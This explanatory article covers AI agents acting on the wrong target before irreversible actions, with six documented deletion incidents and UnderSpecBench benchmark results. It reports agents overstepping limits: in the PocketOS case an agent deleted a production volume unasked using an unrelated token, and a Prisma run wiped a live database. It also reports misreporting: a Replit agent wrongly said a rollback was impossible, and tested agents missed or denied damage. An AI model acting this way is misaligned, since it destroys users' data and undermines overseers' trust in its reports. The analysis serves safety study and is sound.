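# Verifying the target before irreversible actions by autonomous software agents

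## What it means to act on the wrong target

A wrong-target error is the right kind of action applied to the wrong object. For example, an engineer who means to delete a test database might delete the live database of the same name. The command is valid, the engineer has permission to run it, and the server carries it out. People made this mistake long before AI, but companies now let language models issue the same commands, often with nobody reading each one first. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an agent that was given a job on PocketOS's test system but reportedly deleted the company's live database.

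### Agents, harnesses and environments

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next fragment of text from the text so far. On its own it can only write. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes a loop in which the model writes the name and details of an action in a fixed format, and a separate program carries out that action on a computer. The program adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model then writes its next step. A model working in such a loop is an *agent*. A coding agent can read and write files and run programs. An operations agent keeps a service running by restarting servers, changing settings and deleting old data.

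The *harness* is the program around the model. It assembles the model's input, runs the commands the model generates and applies the user's permission rules. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to one such harness, describes a typical job in which a user asks the agent to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. It uses each result to choose the next command.

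Claude Code can run any command that its user could run from the same terminal, and the user chooses how much of this needs approval. In manual mode, the harness requires the user's approval for file edits and shell commands. In auto mode, the default for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky, without asking the user. Other set-ups have no such filter, and Ji and colleagues point out that the agent's own judgement is then the only check between an instruction and an irreversible effect.

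The model makes that judgement using only its current input, which includes the instructions, some files and the output of earlier commands. It keeps no memory between sessions, apart from notes that some harnesses save and feed back in. When a long session exceeds the space available for input, Claude Code replaces the older text with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost. Those could include a restriction such as "Work only on the test system", which a user would typically write at the start.

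Most software companies keep several copies of their system for different purposes, called *environments*. Production is the live one, with real customers and data. Staging is where engineers test changes before they go live. These tests are only useful if staging resembles production, so it usually has the same databases, services and folders, under the same names. An engineer or an agent can often reach both environments from the same terminal window.

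### Three different errors

Suppose an agent is asked to restart the payments service in staging. If it deletes the service, it has taken the wrong action. If it restarts the payments service in production, it has taken the right action on the wrong target. If it restarts every service in staging, it has included the right target but acted too widely.

*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) formally distinguishes a wrong action from a wrong target. Suppose *t* and *e* are the action and object the agent chose, and *t\** and *e\** are the ones the user meant. A wrong action is *t ≠ t\**. A wrong-target error, which the paper calls an entity binding failure, is *t = t\** and *e ≠ e\**. If an action involves several objects, such as a recipient and an attachment, one wrong object is enough.

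An agent can choose the right tool every time and still act on the wrong target. In one test of 60 office tasks on five models, no run used the wrong tool, yet the methods that acted without first settling the target hit the wrong object in 24 to 26% of runs. The tasks were built around ambiguous references, so these rates shouldn't be expected in everyday work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which sorts agents' mistakes into 88 categories, also lists a wrong target separately from a wrong tool and from a destructive action.

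Over-scope errors need their own definition because the right object may be among those affected. For each task in their test, which covers routine server and repository work, Ji and colleagues list the objects the agent should change and those it must leave alone, then compare the system before and after the run. They mark a run as wrong-target if the agent acted on an object other than the intended one, and as over-scope if it affected more objects or used a more destructive operation than the task required.

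A run can count as both wrong-target and over-scope, and the boundary is not quite clear because the over-scope category also includes actions that affect another owner's resources or another partition of the system. A deletion in the wrong environment seems better classed as a wrong-target error, since the agent may have acted on only one object, but the wrong one.

The two errors need different checks. Checking that the target is the staging server would prevent the production restart, but it wouldn't stop the agent from restarting everything in staging. A cap on the number of services per command would prevent the second error but not the first.

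### The name and the thing it picks out

A command specifies its target with an *identifier* (a name, a path, a number, an address), and the computer works out which object that identifier refers to. *Naming and Binding of Objects* (Saltzer, 1978), the classic account of this process, defines a *context* as a mapping from names to objects, and says that to *resolve* a name is to look it up in a context. The target therefore depends on both the name and the context, and often only the name appears in the command.

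Take this line, addressed to the database system PostgreSQL:

`dropdb orders`

It destroys the database called "orders". Nothing in it specifies a server. Now imagine two terminal sessions with one setting different:

| | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| Default server (PGHOST) | staging-db.example | prod-db.example |
| Command | `dropdb orders` | `dropdb orders` |
| What disappears | the test copy | the live order records |

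According to PostgreSQL's *dropdb* page, the command goes to the default server unless the user names another, and the variable PGHOST can supply that default. A startup script, a colleague's configuration file or an earlier command may have set the variable. PostgreSQL's *Environment Variables* page lists similar settings for the port, user name, database and password file, among many others. The command also has an optional confirmation prompt. In the manual's example, the user specifies a server, but the prompt shows only the database name. The prompt would therefore be identical for two databases with the same name on different servers.

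Saltzer described this fault in 1978 as the wrong implicit context. His example was the file name, which many systems look up in the current folder. The same instruction to delete the folder "build" can therefore remove different folders, depending on which folder is current.

Kubernetes is a system for running programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. Its command-line tool groups a cluster, a partition of that cluster and a user under one label, so a single setting selects all three, according to Kubernetes' *Organizing Cluster Access Using kubeconfig Files*. The tool uses the current group unless a command overrides it. The current choice is stored in a file, so switching in one terminal window can redirect commands in another window that reads the same file. If the user has listed several such files, the tool merges them and, for each setting, uses the value from the first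 file that supplies one. Credentials can also select the target. With many online services, a request to list "my servers" returns the servers of whichever account the access key belongs to.

The same name can also come to refer to a different object, a problem Saltzer called unstable bindings. In Kubernetes, for example, someone can delete an object and create a new one under the old name (*Object Names and IDs*). The two objects have different system-generated IDs, but a command that identifies its target by name does not include the ID.

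An agent can therefore reach the wrong target in two ways. It can pick the wrong identifier, as when a user asks it to email Alex and it chooses the wrong Alex. It can also pick the identifier the user meant, but in a session where that identifier resolves to a different target. The second error is harder to spot in a transcript because the command itself is correct.

An agent can often query the server's identity before it acts, but agents frequently proceed on an assumption instead. *Failure as a Process* (2026) traced the decisive error in 1,184 failed runs of command-line agents. The most common cause, at 30.7% of runs, was a false premise, meaning an unverified assumption about the task or the environment. That category covers much more than wrong targets, but it includes an agent that runs `dropdb orders` in session B because it assumes, without checking, that it is connected to staging.

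### Why the command reports success

A deletion like this succeeds only if the command is well formed, a database of that name exists, and the user has the right to delete it. All three conditions hold in session B. The server has no information about what anyone intended, so it deletes the database and returns no error, which makes this a *silent failure*. If staging and production had used different database names, the command would have failed because the server would not have found a database with the given name. Staging is a good rehearsal because it resembles production, but that resemblance includes the database name and so removes this protection.

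The lack of an error message is particularly harmful for an agent because it uses the result of each command to choose its next step. An agent that mistypes a command reads the error message and tries again, but after a command that runs on the wrong target, it sees no error and moves on. A follow-up check may not help either. If the agent asks for a list of databases, the request goes to the same wrong server, and "orders" is missing from the list, as the task required.

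An evaluation can miss the error too, as Suresh Babu and Indukuri observe, if it scores only the choice of tool, the validity of the call or the completion of the task. Ji and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes the wrong branch of a code repository but has still "done something" by a completion score.

### What counts as irreversible

Whether an action can be undone depends on who is trying to undo it and what resources they have. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for an exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist. The actor must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. Finally, no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. A log of every change might meet only the first requirement.

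An *irreversible action*, then, is one whose effect the actor cannot undo with the means at hand. A deletion can be irreversible for the agent that ran it and a nuisance for the administrator who holds the backups. Waghmare and Sufi grade actions on a scale:

- R0 actions have no outside effect.
- R1 actions are ones the actor can restore exactly.
- R2 actions are ones the actor can make good at a known and limited cost.
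- R3 covers cases where recovery takes another person, an outside process or open-ended effort.
- R4 covers consequences that nobody can recall or compensate, such as the disclosure of private data.

The agent cannot undo R4 or much of R3. Even a working undo can cause harm. In one set of trials with files that someone else had edited after the agent, restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work every time.

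Claude Code can undo some of an agent's actions but not others. The harness saves a copy of each file before the agent edits it, so the user can rewind the edit. Anthropic states that the harness cannot do this for databases, online services or deployments. A file edit and a database deletion may still appear in the transcript as two ordinary steps in a row, although only the file edit has a built-in undo.

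A mistake about the target invalidates the whole risk assessment, because the options for recovery depend on the target. Deleting the staging database might be an R2 action if a script can rebuild it from sample data, while the same command in production might be R4. An agent that assesses the deletion with the wrong database in mind can reason correctly and still misjudge the damage.

### The same error in surgery

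Surgeons also sometimes act on the wrong target. Wrong-site surgery is an operation on the wrong side or part of the body, and many sources also count operations on the wrong patient and wrong procedures. *The 5th anniversary of the "Universal Protocol"* (Stahel, Mehler and colleagues, 2009) estimates that 20 to 30% of wrong-site and wrong-patient cases begin before the patient enters hospital, with a clinic note that gives the wrong side, a mislabelled X-ray or a mix-up between patients with similar names. The error is severe but rare per operation, though estimates of its frequency differ. The paper cites one study of malpractice claims that found about one case in 113,000 operations, and another that put the US total at 1,300 to 2,700 a year. Since July 2004 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required a standard check of patient, procedure and site known as the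 Universal Protocol. Medicine thus has two decades of data on what happens when trained people must verify a target before an irreversible act, whereas coding agents came into wide use only in 2025. Unlike a program, a surgical team depends on attention, and the paper warns that the protocol can decay into a ritual. A program can repeat a lookup before every command without tiring, but repeating it doesn't help if the lookup goes to the wrong server.

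## Incidents in which agents and people changed the wrong system

Engineers and agents have both destroyed live data while trying to delete something else. The table lists six incidents documented in enough detail to show where the actual target differed from the intended one. People caused the first two and agents caused the other four. For an agent, "intended" means only what its instructions and earlier steps imply.

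| Incident | Intended target | What changed | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, January 2017 | Data folder on the standby server | The same folder on the live server | Wrong session |
| Atlassian, April 2022 | An old app on each customer's site | The whole site | Identifier of the wrong type |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Duplicate cloud resources | The live course platform | Stale record |
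| PocketOS, April 2026 | Something in staging | The production database and its backups | Unstated scope |
| Supabase and Prisma, July 2026 | A disposable database | The live database | Misplaced connection string |
| Windows junctions, September 2026 | An old copy of a project | The copy and the live project | Path that points elsewhere |

The evidence varies in quality. GitLab and Atlassian published detailed post-mortems, and the founder of DataTalks.Club wrote up his own mistake. In the PocketOS case, the customer and the hosting company each gave an account, and each had a reason to blame the other. The last two cases rest on developers' Reddit posts, which journalists repeated.

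### GitLab, 2017

In January 2017, GitLab, which hosts software projects, depended on one live database server, db1.cluster.gitlab.com, and a standby, db2.cluster.gitlab.com, which kept a current copy. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), heavy load broke the copying on the evening of January 31. To restart it, the engineers had to empty the data folder on the standby and run a program that copies everything from the live server.

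An engineer emptied the folder, but the program hung and printed nothing useful. It was waiting for the live server to start sending data, which is normal, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's manual explained this clearly. After several attempted fixes, one engineer suspected that the earlier attempts had left files behind and tried to empty the folder again, but ran the command on db1. The engineer noticed after a second or two and stopped it. Only about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB remained, according to notes from that night quoted by InfoQ (2017).

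This is the same error as running `dropdb orders` in the wrong terminal window. The two server names differ by one character, so a glance at the name might not have been enough to catch it. The folder's size was a better clue, because the engineer expected an empty folder or at most a few leftover files, and it held 300 GB. GitLab's list of fixes included a command prompt that distinguishes hosts and environments more clearly.

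Recovery nearly failed as well. The standby was already empty. The storage for the daily backups was empty too, because the backup program was too old for the database and stopped with an error every time. It emailed warnings, but the mail server rejected them. GitLab had never switched on disk snapshots for its database servers. Most of the data survived because an engineer happened to have copied the production database by hand about six hours earlier, for an unrelated test in staging. Copying it back took around 18 hours. GitLab estimated that it permanently lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts.

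### Atlassian, 2022

Atlassian sells software for planning and documenting work. Each customer has a "site" that contains its products and apps. In 2022 the company wanted to remove an old app from the sites that still had it, because one of its products now included the same functions. One team requested the deletion and another ran it with an existing script.

The requesting team supplied site identifiers instead of app identifiers. Atlassian (2022) explains in its post-incident review that the deletion service accepted both kinds and deleted whatever the identifier referred to, without warning whether it was about to delete an app or a site. On 5 April the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes.

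Atlassian had three safeguards that could have caught this:

- Other engineers reviewed the script, but they looked at which service it called and how, and did not check what the identifiers referred to.
- The team tested the script in staging, where the production identifiers did not exist, so the test could not show that they were wrong.
- The first production run covered only 30 sites and worked perfectly. The identifiers for those 30 came from before the misunderstanding and were the correct app identifiers.

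The trial run is the most instructive of these because it looks like good practice. It tested the script thoroughly but did not check the next list, which came from a different source. Looking up the type of each identifier on that list would have exposed the error at the first entry.

Monitoring also raised no alarm, because the script deleted the Atlassian sites through a standard workflow. The first customer complained eight minutes after the script started, and the script ran for another 15 minutes. In an earlier account, quoted in iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*, Atlassian's technology chief described a second mistake. The team ran the script in the mode that deleted sites permanently instead of the mode that kept them recoverable.

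The company still had backups, and no customer lost more than five minutes of data. But its engineers had only restored one site at a time before, and their first method took about 70 steps. Some customers waited up to 14 days for their sites to be restored.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

DataTalks.Club runs online courses in data engineering. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the loss of its platform in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a written configuration. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. The command `terraform destroy` deletes everything listed in that file, so the command itself does not name its targets.

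Grigorev was using Claude Code to add a second website to the same Terraform setup. The agent had advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he wanted to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The error then took shape in stages:

1. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing platform and began to create everything again.
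2. He noticed that the list of new resources was far too long and stopped the run. Some duplicates already existed, so he asked the agent to find and delete only those.
3. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer, for the agent to use as a comparison. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
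4. The agent reported that it could not finish the clean-up the first way and would use `terraform destroy`, since Terraform had created the resources. This sounded reasonable to him, and he let it run.

Replacing the state file in step 3 changed what the command would delete. Before the replacement, it would presumably have removed only the duplicates. Afterwards, it removed the live database, the private network, the load balancers and the automated snapshots. The replacement file, often called stale, was the older of the two, but it was accurate enough for Terraform to find the production resources it listed, which were not the ones meant to be deleted.

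Fortune (2026) identified the set-up mistake on the new laptop as the root cause. That mistake explains the duplicates, but Grigorev had already caught it by reading a list of Terraform's planned actions. A list of what `terraform destroy` would delete would have included the course database. His timeline describes the destroy command as "auto-approve", which means that it ran without a confirmation prompt.

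Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that was not visible in Grigorev's own account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows of course answers. He now reviews every plan himself and runs the destructive commands by hand.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at the hosting company Railway, but that volume held the production database. To delete it, the agent used an access token it had found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane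 had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also gave access to the rest of the account.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so the action was wrong as well as the target. The deletion request contained a token and a long volume number, neither of which specified an environment. The restriction to staging existed only in the agent's instructions, which Railway's server never received. If the agent had first looked up which environment and service used the volume, it should have found that the volume belonged to production.

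Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the request and on the fact that the agent's token worked on production, but they disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane wrote that they could not be limited by environment and that every token had full power. According to Abdelwahab, Railway did offer narrower tokens, including some for a single environment, but its set-up page did not make the choice obvious, and Crane's token had the broadest access possible.

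Crane and Abdelwahab also differ on the damage, mainly because Crane wrote first. He believed the backups had been deleted with the volume, because Railway's documentation warned that this would happen, and he restored a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, but that Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere. On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions of this kind.

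Sources also disagree about the date. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) shows that Crane posted about the deletion on Saturday 25 April. The post says it happened "yesterday afternoon", and Crane also describes 23 April as the day before the incident. Both details point to Friday 24 April, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing. The entry in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is dated 27 April. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", although 25 April was a Saturday.

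### Supabase and Prisma, July 2026

Prisma is a tool that manages the structure of a database: which tables it has and what they contain. Developers change the structure through *migrations*, files of commands that run in a fixed order. To plan a new migration, older versions of Prisma work out the structure that the earlier migrations produce by running them all in a second, disposable database called the *shadow database*. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run because the migrations have to start from an empty database. It shows no confirmation prompt, since a shadow database should never contain anything worth keeping.

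Prisma usually creates and deletes the shadow database itself. Many hosting companies don't allow this, so their customers have to create one and give Prisma its address. Prisma then wipes whatever database is at that address.

In late July a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to a production database hosted by Supabase and let it run commands and fix problems on its own. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) reconstructs the incident from the developer's Reddit post. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure, and gave the production database's address as the shadow database. Prisma wiped the production database and began to rebuild its tables from an outdated set of migrations. All 22 tables lost their contents, including users and reviews, and two of the tables disappeared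 because the old migrations did not include them.

The address led to a real database that the agent had permission to use. The mistake was putting it in a setting meant for a disposable database. A reviewer who looked only at the verb would probably have approved the command, because "diff" sounds like a read-only comparison. The developer could have compared the shadow address with the production address, but two different addresses can lead to the same database. Counting the rows would have been safer, because a disposable database should not contain any users.

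The site was a personal project, and the developer could restore much, but not all, of its content from backups and other sources. Madden mentions another case with a similar cause, in which an agent dropped 87 tables because a settings file pointed to production. Madden leads the team that builds Prisma, and the post promotes a new version without a shadow database, so it isn't a neutral source for the claim that such losses are "tool failures". Its description of the mechanism does match Antipov's account.

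### Windows junctions, September 2026

A *junction* is a Windows folder entry that points to another location on the disk. It looks like an ordinary folder, but a program that opens it sees the files at that location.

A developer asked Claude Code to refresh a copy of a project. The existing script could not update the copy in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The copy contained 614 junctions (links to other directories). Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("I broke something"), reports from the developer's analysis that the script followed these links into the live project and deleted the files there. The script logged 55,550 deletions in 103 seconds. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old copy, and the developer attributed the other 48,218 to the live project.

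The agent chose the right folder to delete but was wrong about which files were inside it. This is also an over-scope error under the previous section's definitions, because the deletion included the intended copy along with files outside it. The script could have caught the error by working out each file's real location and stopping at the first one outside the copy. Checking only the path as written would not have helped, because every path began with the copy's name.

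The deletion also damaged the project's `.git` folder, which holds its version history, and the developer had no current copy on another server. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable. This is the only one of the six cases without a reported recovery, and its evidence is among the weakest. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and the developer has since deleted the original post, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

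In a possibly related complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reported that Codex deleted about 240 GB from personal folders that the user had remapped from one drive to another. If the remapping caused the loss, the mechanism would be similar, but the report alone doesn't establish that it did.

### What the six causes share

In all six cases the command was valid and the credentials worked. A check of the command's form would have passed every one, and at Atlassian such a check did. The evidence of the mistake was in the target: the size of a folder, the type of an identifier, the contents of a state file. A single query would probably have revealed it each time, though it is easier to know which query to run after the incident. To catch these mistakes beforehand, an engineer or an agent would have to run the query before every destructive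 command, and the great majority of those queries would find nothing wrong.

Four of the destructive steps were improvised after something else had failed. GitLab's copying program hung, and the PocketOS agent hit a credential mismatch. The DataTalks.Club agent could not finish its clean-up with its first method, and the agent in the junction case found that the existing script didn't work. A review of the original plan would therefore have missed these deletions. Atlassian's deletion was planned, reviewed and tested, but it still went wrong.

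Noticing the mistake quickly did little to limit the damage. The GitLab engineer reacted within about two seconds but still lost almost the entire folder. In the junction case, the agent reported the problem only after its script had finished.

The six categories describe where each mistake arose, and they overlap. PocketOS could also count as a permissions failure. With both a stale state file and a misplaced address, a tool takes its target from a setting that the actor did not check. The categories are still worth separating because they need different checks. Printing the server's name would have helped GitLab but not Atlassian, whose script was connected to the right system throughout.

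### What an agent's explanation is worth

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done this. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not verified this. Crane published the reply as a confession "on the record", and Tom's Hardware concluded that the agent "knew" it was in the wrong.

The model's admission that it guessed does not show that it considered the risk at the time, or that it had any definite assumption about the volume. The model generated the reply by continuing its input, which by then included the deletion, the safety rules and a question about why the deletion had happened. An admission of guessing is a plausible continuation of that text, whatever process produced the deletion.

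Some parts of the agent's reply can and should be checked. The agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete the volume, which Crane confirms. It also wrote that it looked nothing up beforehand, and the session log could show whether this is true. It suggested that staging and production might have shared the volume, but neither Crane nor Abdelwahab reports that they did. The confession is not reliable even about the rules, because the rule the agent quoted against itself was about destructive commands in Git, the version-control program, whereas the deletion was a request to a hosting company.

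What an agent writes before it acts deserves more weight than an apology it writes afterwards, because only the earlier text is part of the input from which the model generates the command. At DataTalks.Club, the agent gave its reason for using `terraform destroy` before running it. That reasoning may have influenced the choice, though it might not fully explain it.

Agents can also be wrong about the consequences of their actions. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes a case from July 2025 in which an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a customer's production database and then told him that a rollback was impossible, although the platform's rollback did restore the data. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recovery or overwritten the remaining data.

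The same paper tested how well agents report damage. The researchers gave small open models database tasks with hidden hazards and compared the agents' final reports with the actual state of the database. At least 20% of the damaging trials ended without a usable report, usually because the agent had reached its limit of 15 turns. In at least 4% of the reports they did write, agents missed or denied the change. Both figures are lower bounds because the scoring accepted some misleading reports. Larger models may do better. The test covered only whether agents correctly reported what happened, which they can look up, and not whether they could explain why it happened, which is harder.

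An agent's messages can still help developers limit the damage. In the Supabase and junction cases, the agent reported the damage without being asked, and an early warning can give the developer a chance to protect whatever remains. But investigators have to determine the cause from the commands, the logs and the state of the system.

### Why these reports cannot give a rate

Press reports can't show what share of agents' destructive commands hit the wrong target, because they don't give the total number of those commands. They also cover an unrepresentative share of the errors, since a deleted test folder usually doesn't make news the way a deleted production database does. Companies have reasons to keep their own mistakes quiet. A single dramatic case can produce dozens of articles, which makes the problem look more common than the number of incidents would justify.

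Early reports can also overstate the damage. Tom's Hardware first described the PocketOS database as irretrievably lost, then later reported its recovery (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The OECD entry, whose summary is AI-generated, still lists significant data loss. A count based on the first articles would include a permanent loss that never happened.

In March 2026 a user reported that Claude Code was erasing uncommitted work every ten minutes, but later found that the cause was a tool of their own that they had left running for testing. The tool reset the folder to match the remote copy each time it checked for updates. The user's evidence against Claude Code included more than 95 log entries at exact ten-minute intervals, a live reproduction and an analysis of the program itself. Bob (2026) called this evidence thorough in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*. Switching off Claude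 Code for ten minutes would have shown that the resets continued without it.

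## How often agents act on the wrong target in tests

Tests can measure how often agents act on the wrong target, which incident reports cannot. The most direct measurement comes from UnderSpecBench, a benchmark that Ji and colleagues released in July 2026. In runs where the agent acted, it acted on a wrong object 9.6% of the time when the instruction identified the target uniquely and 75.1% of the time when the instruction left the target most open. Studies of ordinary work find much lower rates, partly because they count different things.

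### How UnderSpecBench works

The benchmark has 69 task families, each a routine job such as deleting stale branches from a repository, restarting a test deployment or silencing a known alert. The researchers based every family on a documented incident, a published security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. For example, they based tasks that destroy data on the GitLab deletion of 2017.

For each family they wrote one fully explicit instruction, then produced 31 variants by swapping phrases. The variants differ along three axes:

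- Intent has four levels. At the first, the instruction states the action exactly. At higher levels it gives less context and hints at a production system, so the agent has to judge whether the user wants the action now.
- Target also has four levels, from a full and unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- Blast radius, or how far the damage from a mistake would spread, has two levels. The instruction places the job either on a contained system or on a shared or production one.

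Each family has 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 prompts, for a total of 2,208. Within a family, only the wording of the instruction changes. The files, tools and correct answer stay the same, so a consistent difference in behaviour must come from the instruction.

Each run took place in an isolated container, with nobody approving commands. The agents used real programs for Git and file operations, while heavier services such as Kubernetes were simulations that reproduced the real commands and error codes. A script made the before-and-after comparison described earlier. It counted a run as a safe success only if the agent had changed the intended object, touched no wrong object and done nothing broader than the task required.

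The researchers tested five pairings of harness and model. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 each ran in OpenCode, an open-source harness. Haiku also ran in Claude Code, and Codex-5.1-mini also ran in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. Running two of the models in two harnesses each helps to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

### An unclear target did the most harm

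The table shows the outcomes of runs where the agent acted, pooled across the five pairings. Each cell compares the lowest and highest levels of an axis.

| What became less clear or more risky | Safe success | Wrong target | Over-scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intent | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Blast radius | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

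In the logs, agents picked a plausible object from the surrounding files and acted on it without confirming the choice. Vague instructions about the action did less harm than vague instructions about the target, because an agent that knows the object can often work out the action but can't reliably work out which of several old branches the user meant.

The 75.1% figure depends partly on how many matching objects the designers put in each task. An agent choosing at random among four would be wrong 75% of the time. The figure still shows that the agents usually lacked the information to choose correctly and went ahead anyway.

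Even when the target was uniquely named, agents exceeded the scope of the task in 31.4% of runs. This fits the earlier point that checking the target doesn't limit how much a command affects. Some of these runs used prompts with vague intent, so the rate would probably be lower with fully explicit instructions.

Over-scope errors also depended heavily on the kind of system. Across all runs, they occurred in 14.4% of tasks on issue tracking and similar work, 59.8% of tasks on deployment and traffic, and 77.2% of tasks on infrastructure and monitoring. Ji and colleagues attribute this to shared controls, because a change to a routing rule or an alert setting can affect many services even if the user named only one. The infrastructure figure is the least certain, because the paper lists seven task families in that group in one place and three in another.

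### Mentioning production barely slowed the agents

The agents acted almost as often with a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as with a contained one (65.5%), although a careful engineer would hesitate more over a production system than over a test system. Refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%.

The pooled figures hide some variation because they give extra weight to DeepSeek-v4, which acted in 83% of runs at either level. Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode became somewhat more cautious, with its rate of acting falling from 60.0% to 55.0%. The agents also acted less often at the higher levels of the intent axis (58.5%, against 72.3% with clear intent), but those levels contain hints of production too, so some of that drop could be a response to the stakes.

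The blast-radius axis changed only the wording of the instruction, so an agent that inspected the system would have found the same thing in both versions. The test therefore shows that mentioning production in a prompt is a weak safeguard, but it doesn't show how an agent would respond if a query showed that the server was production.

### Which runs the percentages count

The paper's abstract gives a violation rate of 55.8 to 67.8% "of runs", where a violation is a wrong-target error, an over-scope error or both. According to the introduction, this rate counts only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, including those where the agent asked a question or stopped, the rate is 27.0 to 46.3%.

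| Harness and model | Acted | Asked | Wrong target | Any violation | Any violation, if it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 38.3% | 15.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 10.5% | 20.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 1.7% | 31.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 44.5% | 13.1% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 31.8% | 24.3% | 32.6% | 67.8% |

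All columns except the last are shares of all runs. DeepSeek-v4 and Claude Code with Haiku had the same violation rate when they acted, but DeepSeek caused far more violations overall because it acted much more often. It also had the highest rate of safe success, at 36.8% of all runs. A ranking by completed tasks would put it first, even though it hit the wrong target most often.

The same correction applies to the main result. Agents acted in 70.9% of runs with a unique target and 59.5% of runs with the least specified target. Multiplying these by the error rates gives wrong-target errors in about 7% and 45% of all runs, respectively. The increase is still large, but 45% is well below the 75% error rate among runs in which agents acted, because it also counts the runs in which they did not.

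### When agents asked

The agents rarely refused outright. When they held back, they mostly asked a question or stopped after a plan or a dry run. A second language model classified the agents' final messages in these cases, and a human annotator agreed with it on 85 of 100 sampled cases.

The model had a large effect on how often the agent asked the user. Haiku asked frequently in both harnesses, and DeepSeek-v4 almost never did. The harness also had an effect. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, where it tended to stop with a plan or dry run instead. Ji and colleagues suspect that models ask more in Codex because it has an explicit tool for asking the user, but they did not test this by adding or removing the tool.

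Agents asked questions steadily more often as the target became less clear. The researchers' explanation is that only a missing target gives an agent a question that can be answered. An agent that finds three old branches can ask which one to delete. When the intent is vague, it has nothing so specific to ask about, and a warning about production doesn't reveal a missing fact.

This fits the overall pattern, but the evidence on intent is mixed. In Claude Code, Haiku asked questions in 30.2% of runs when the intent was clearest, 63.1% at the third level and 49.6% when it was vaguest. Unclear intent evidently also prompted many questions, up to a point.

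The explanation also suggests that asking the user won't prevent some wrong-target errors. In the earlier example of `dropdb orders`, the name is unique, so the agent sees no choice to ask about, but a setting sends the command to another server. UnderSpecBench varies how clearly the user refers to an object, so it measures how often agents pick the wrong identifier, not how often a correct identifier leads to the wrong system.

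### How far the results carry over

None of the five pairings used a leading model, and Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models built for speed and low cost. Stronger models may ask more often or search more thoroughly for evidence of what the user meant. Each task also has only one accepted action, so the script could mark a defensible alternative as an error. A question does not count as a success, even when asking is the right action.

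Most of the differences Ji and colleagues list between their tests and real use would make errors less common in real use, even though they call their rates a "lower-bound stress test". Real operators have more context for identifying a target, and many harnesses require approval for risky commands. Approval may help less than it seems, since Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic.

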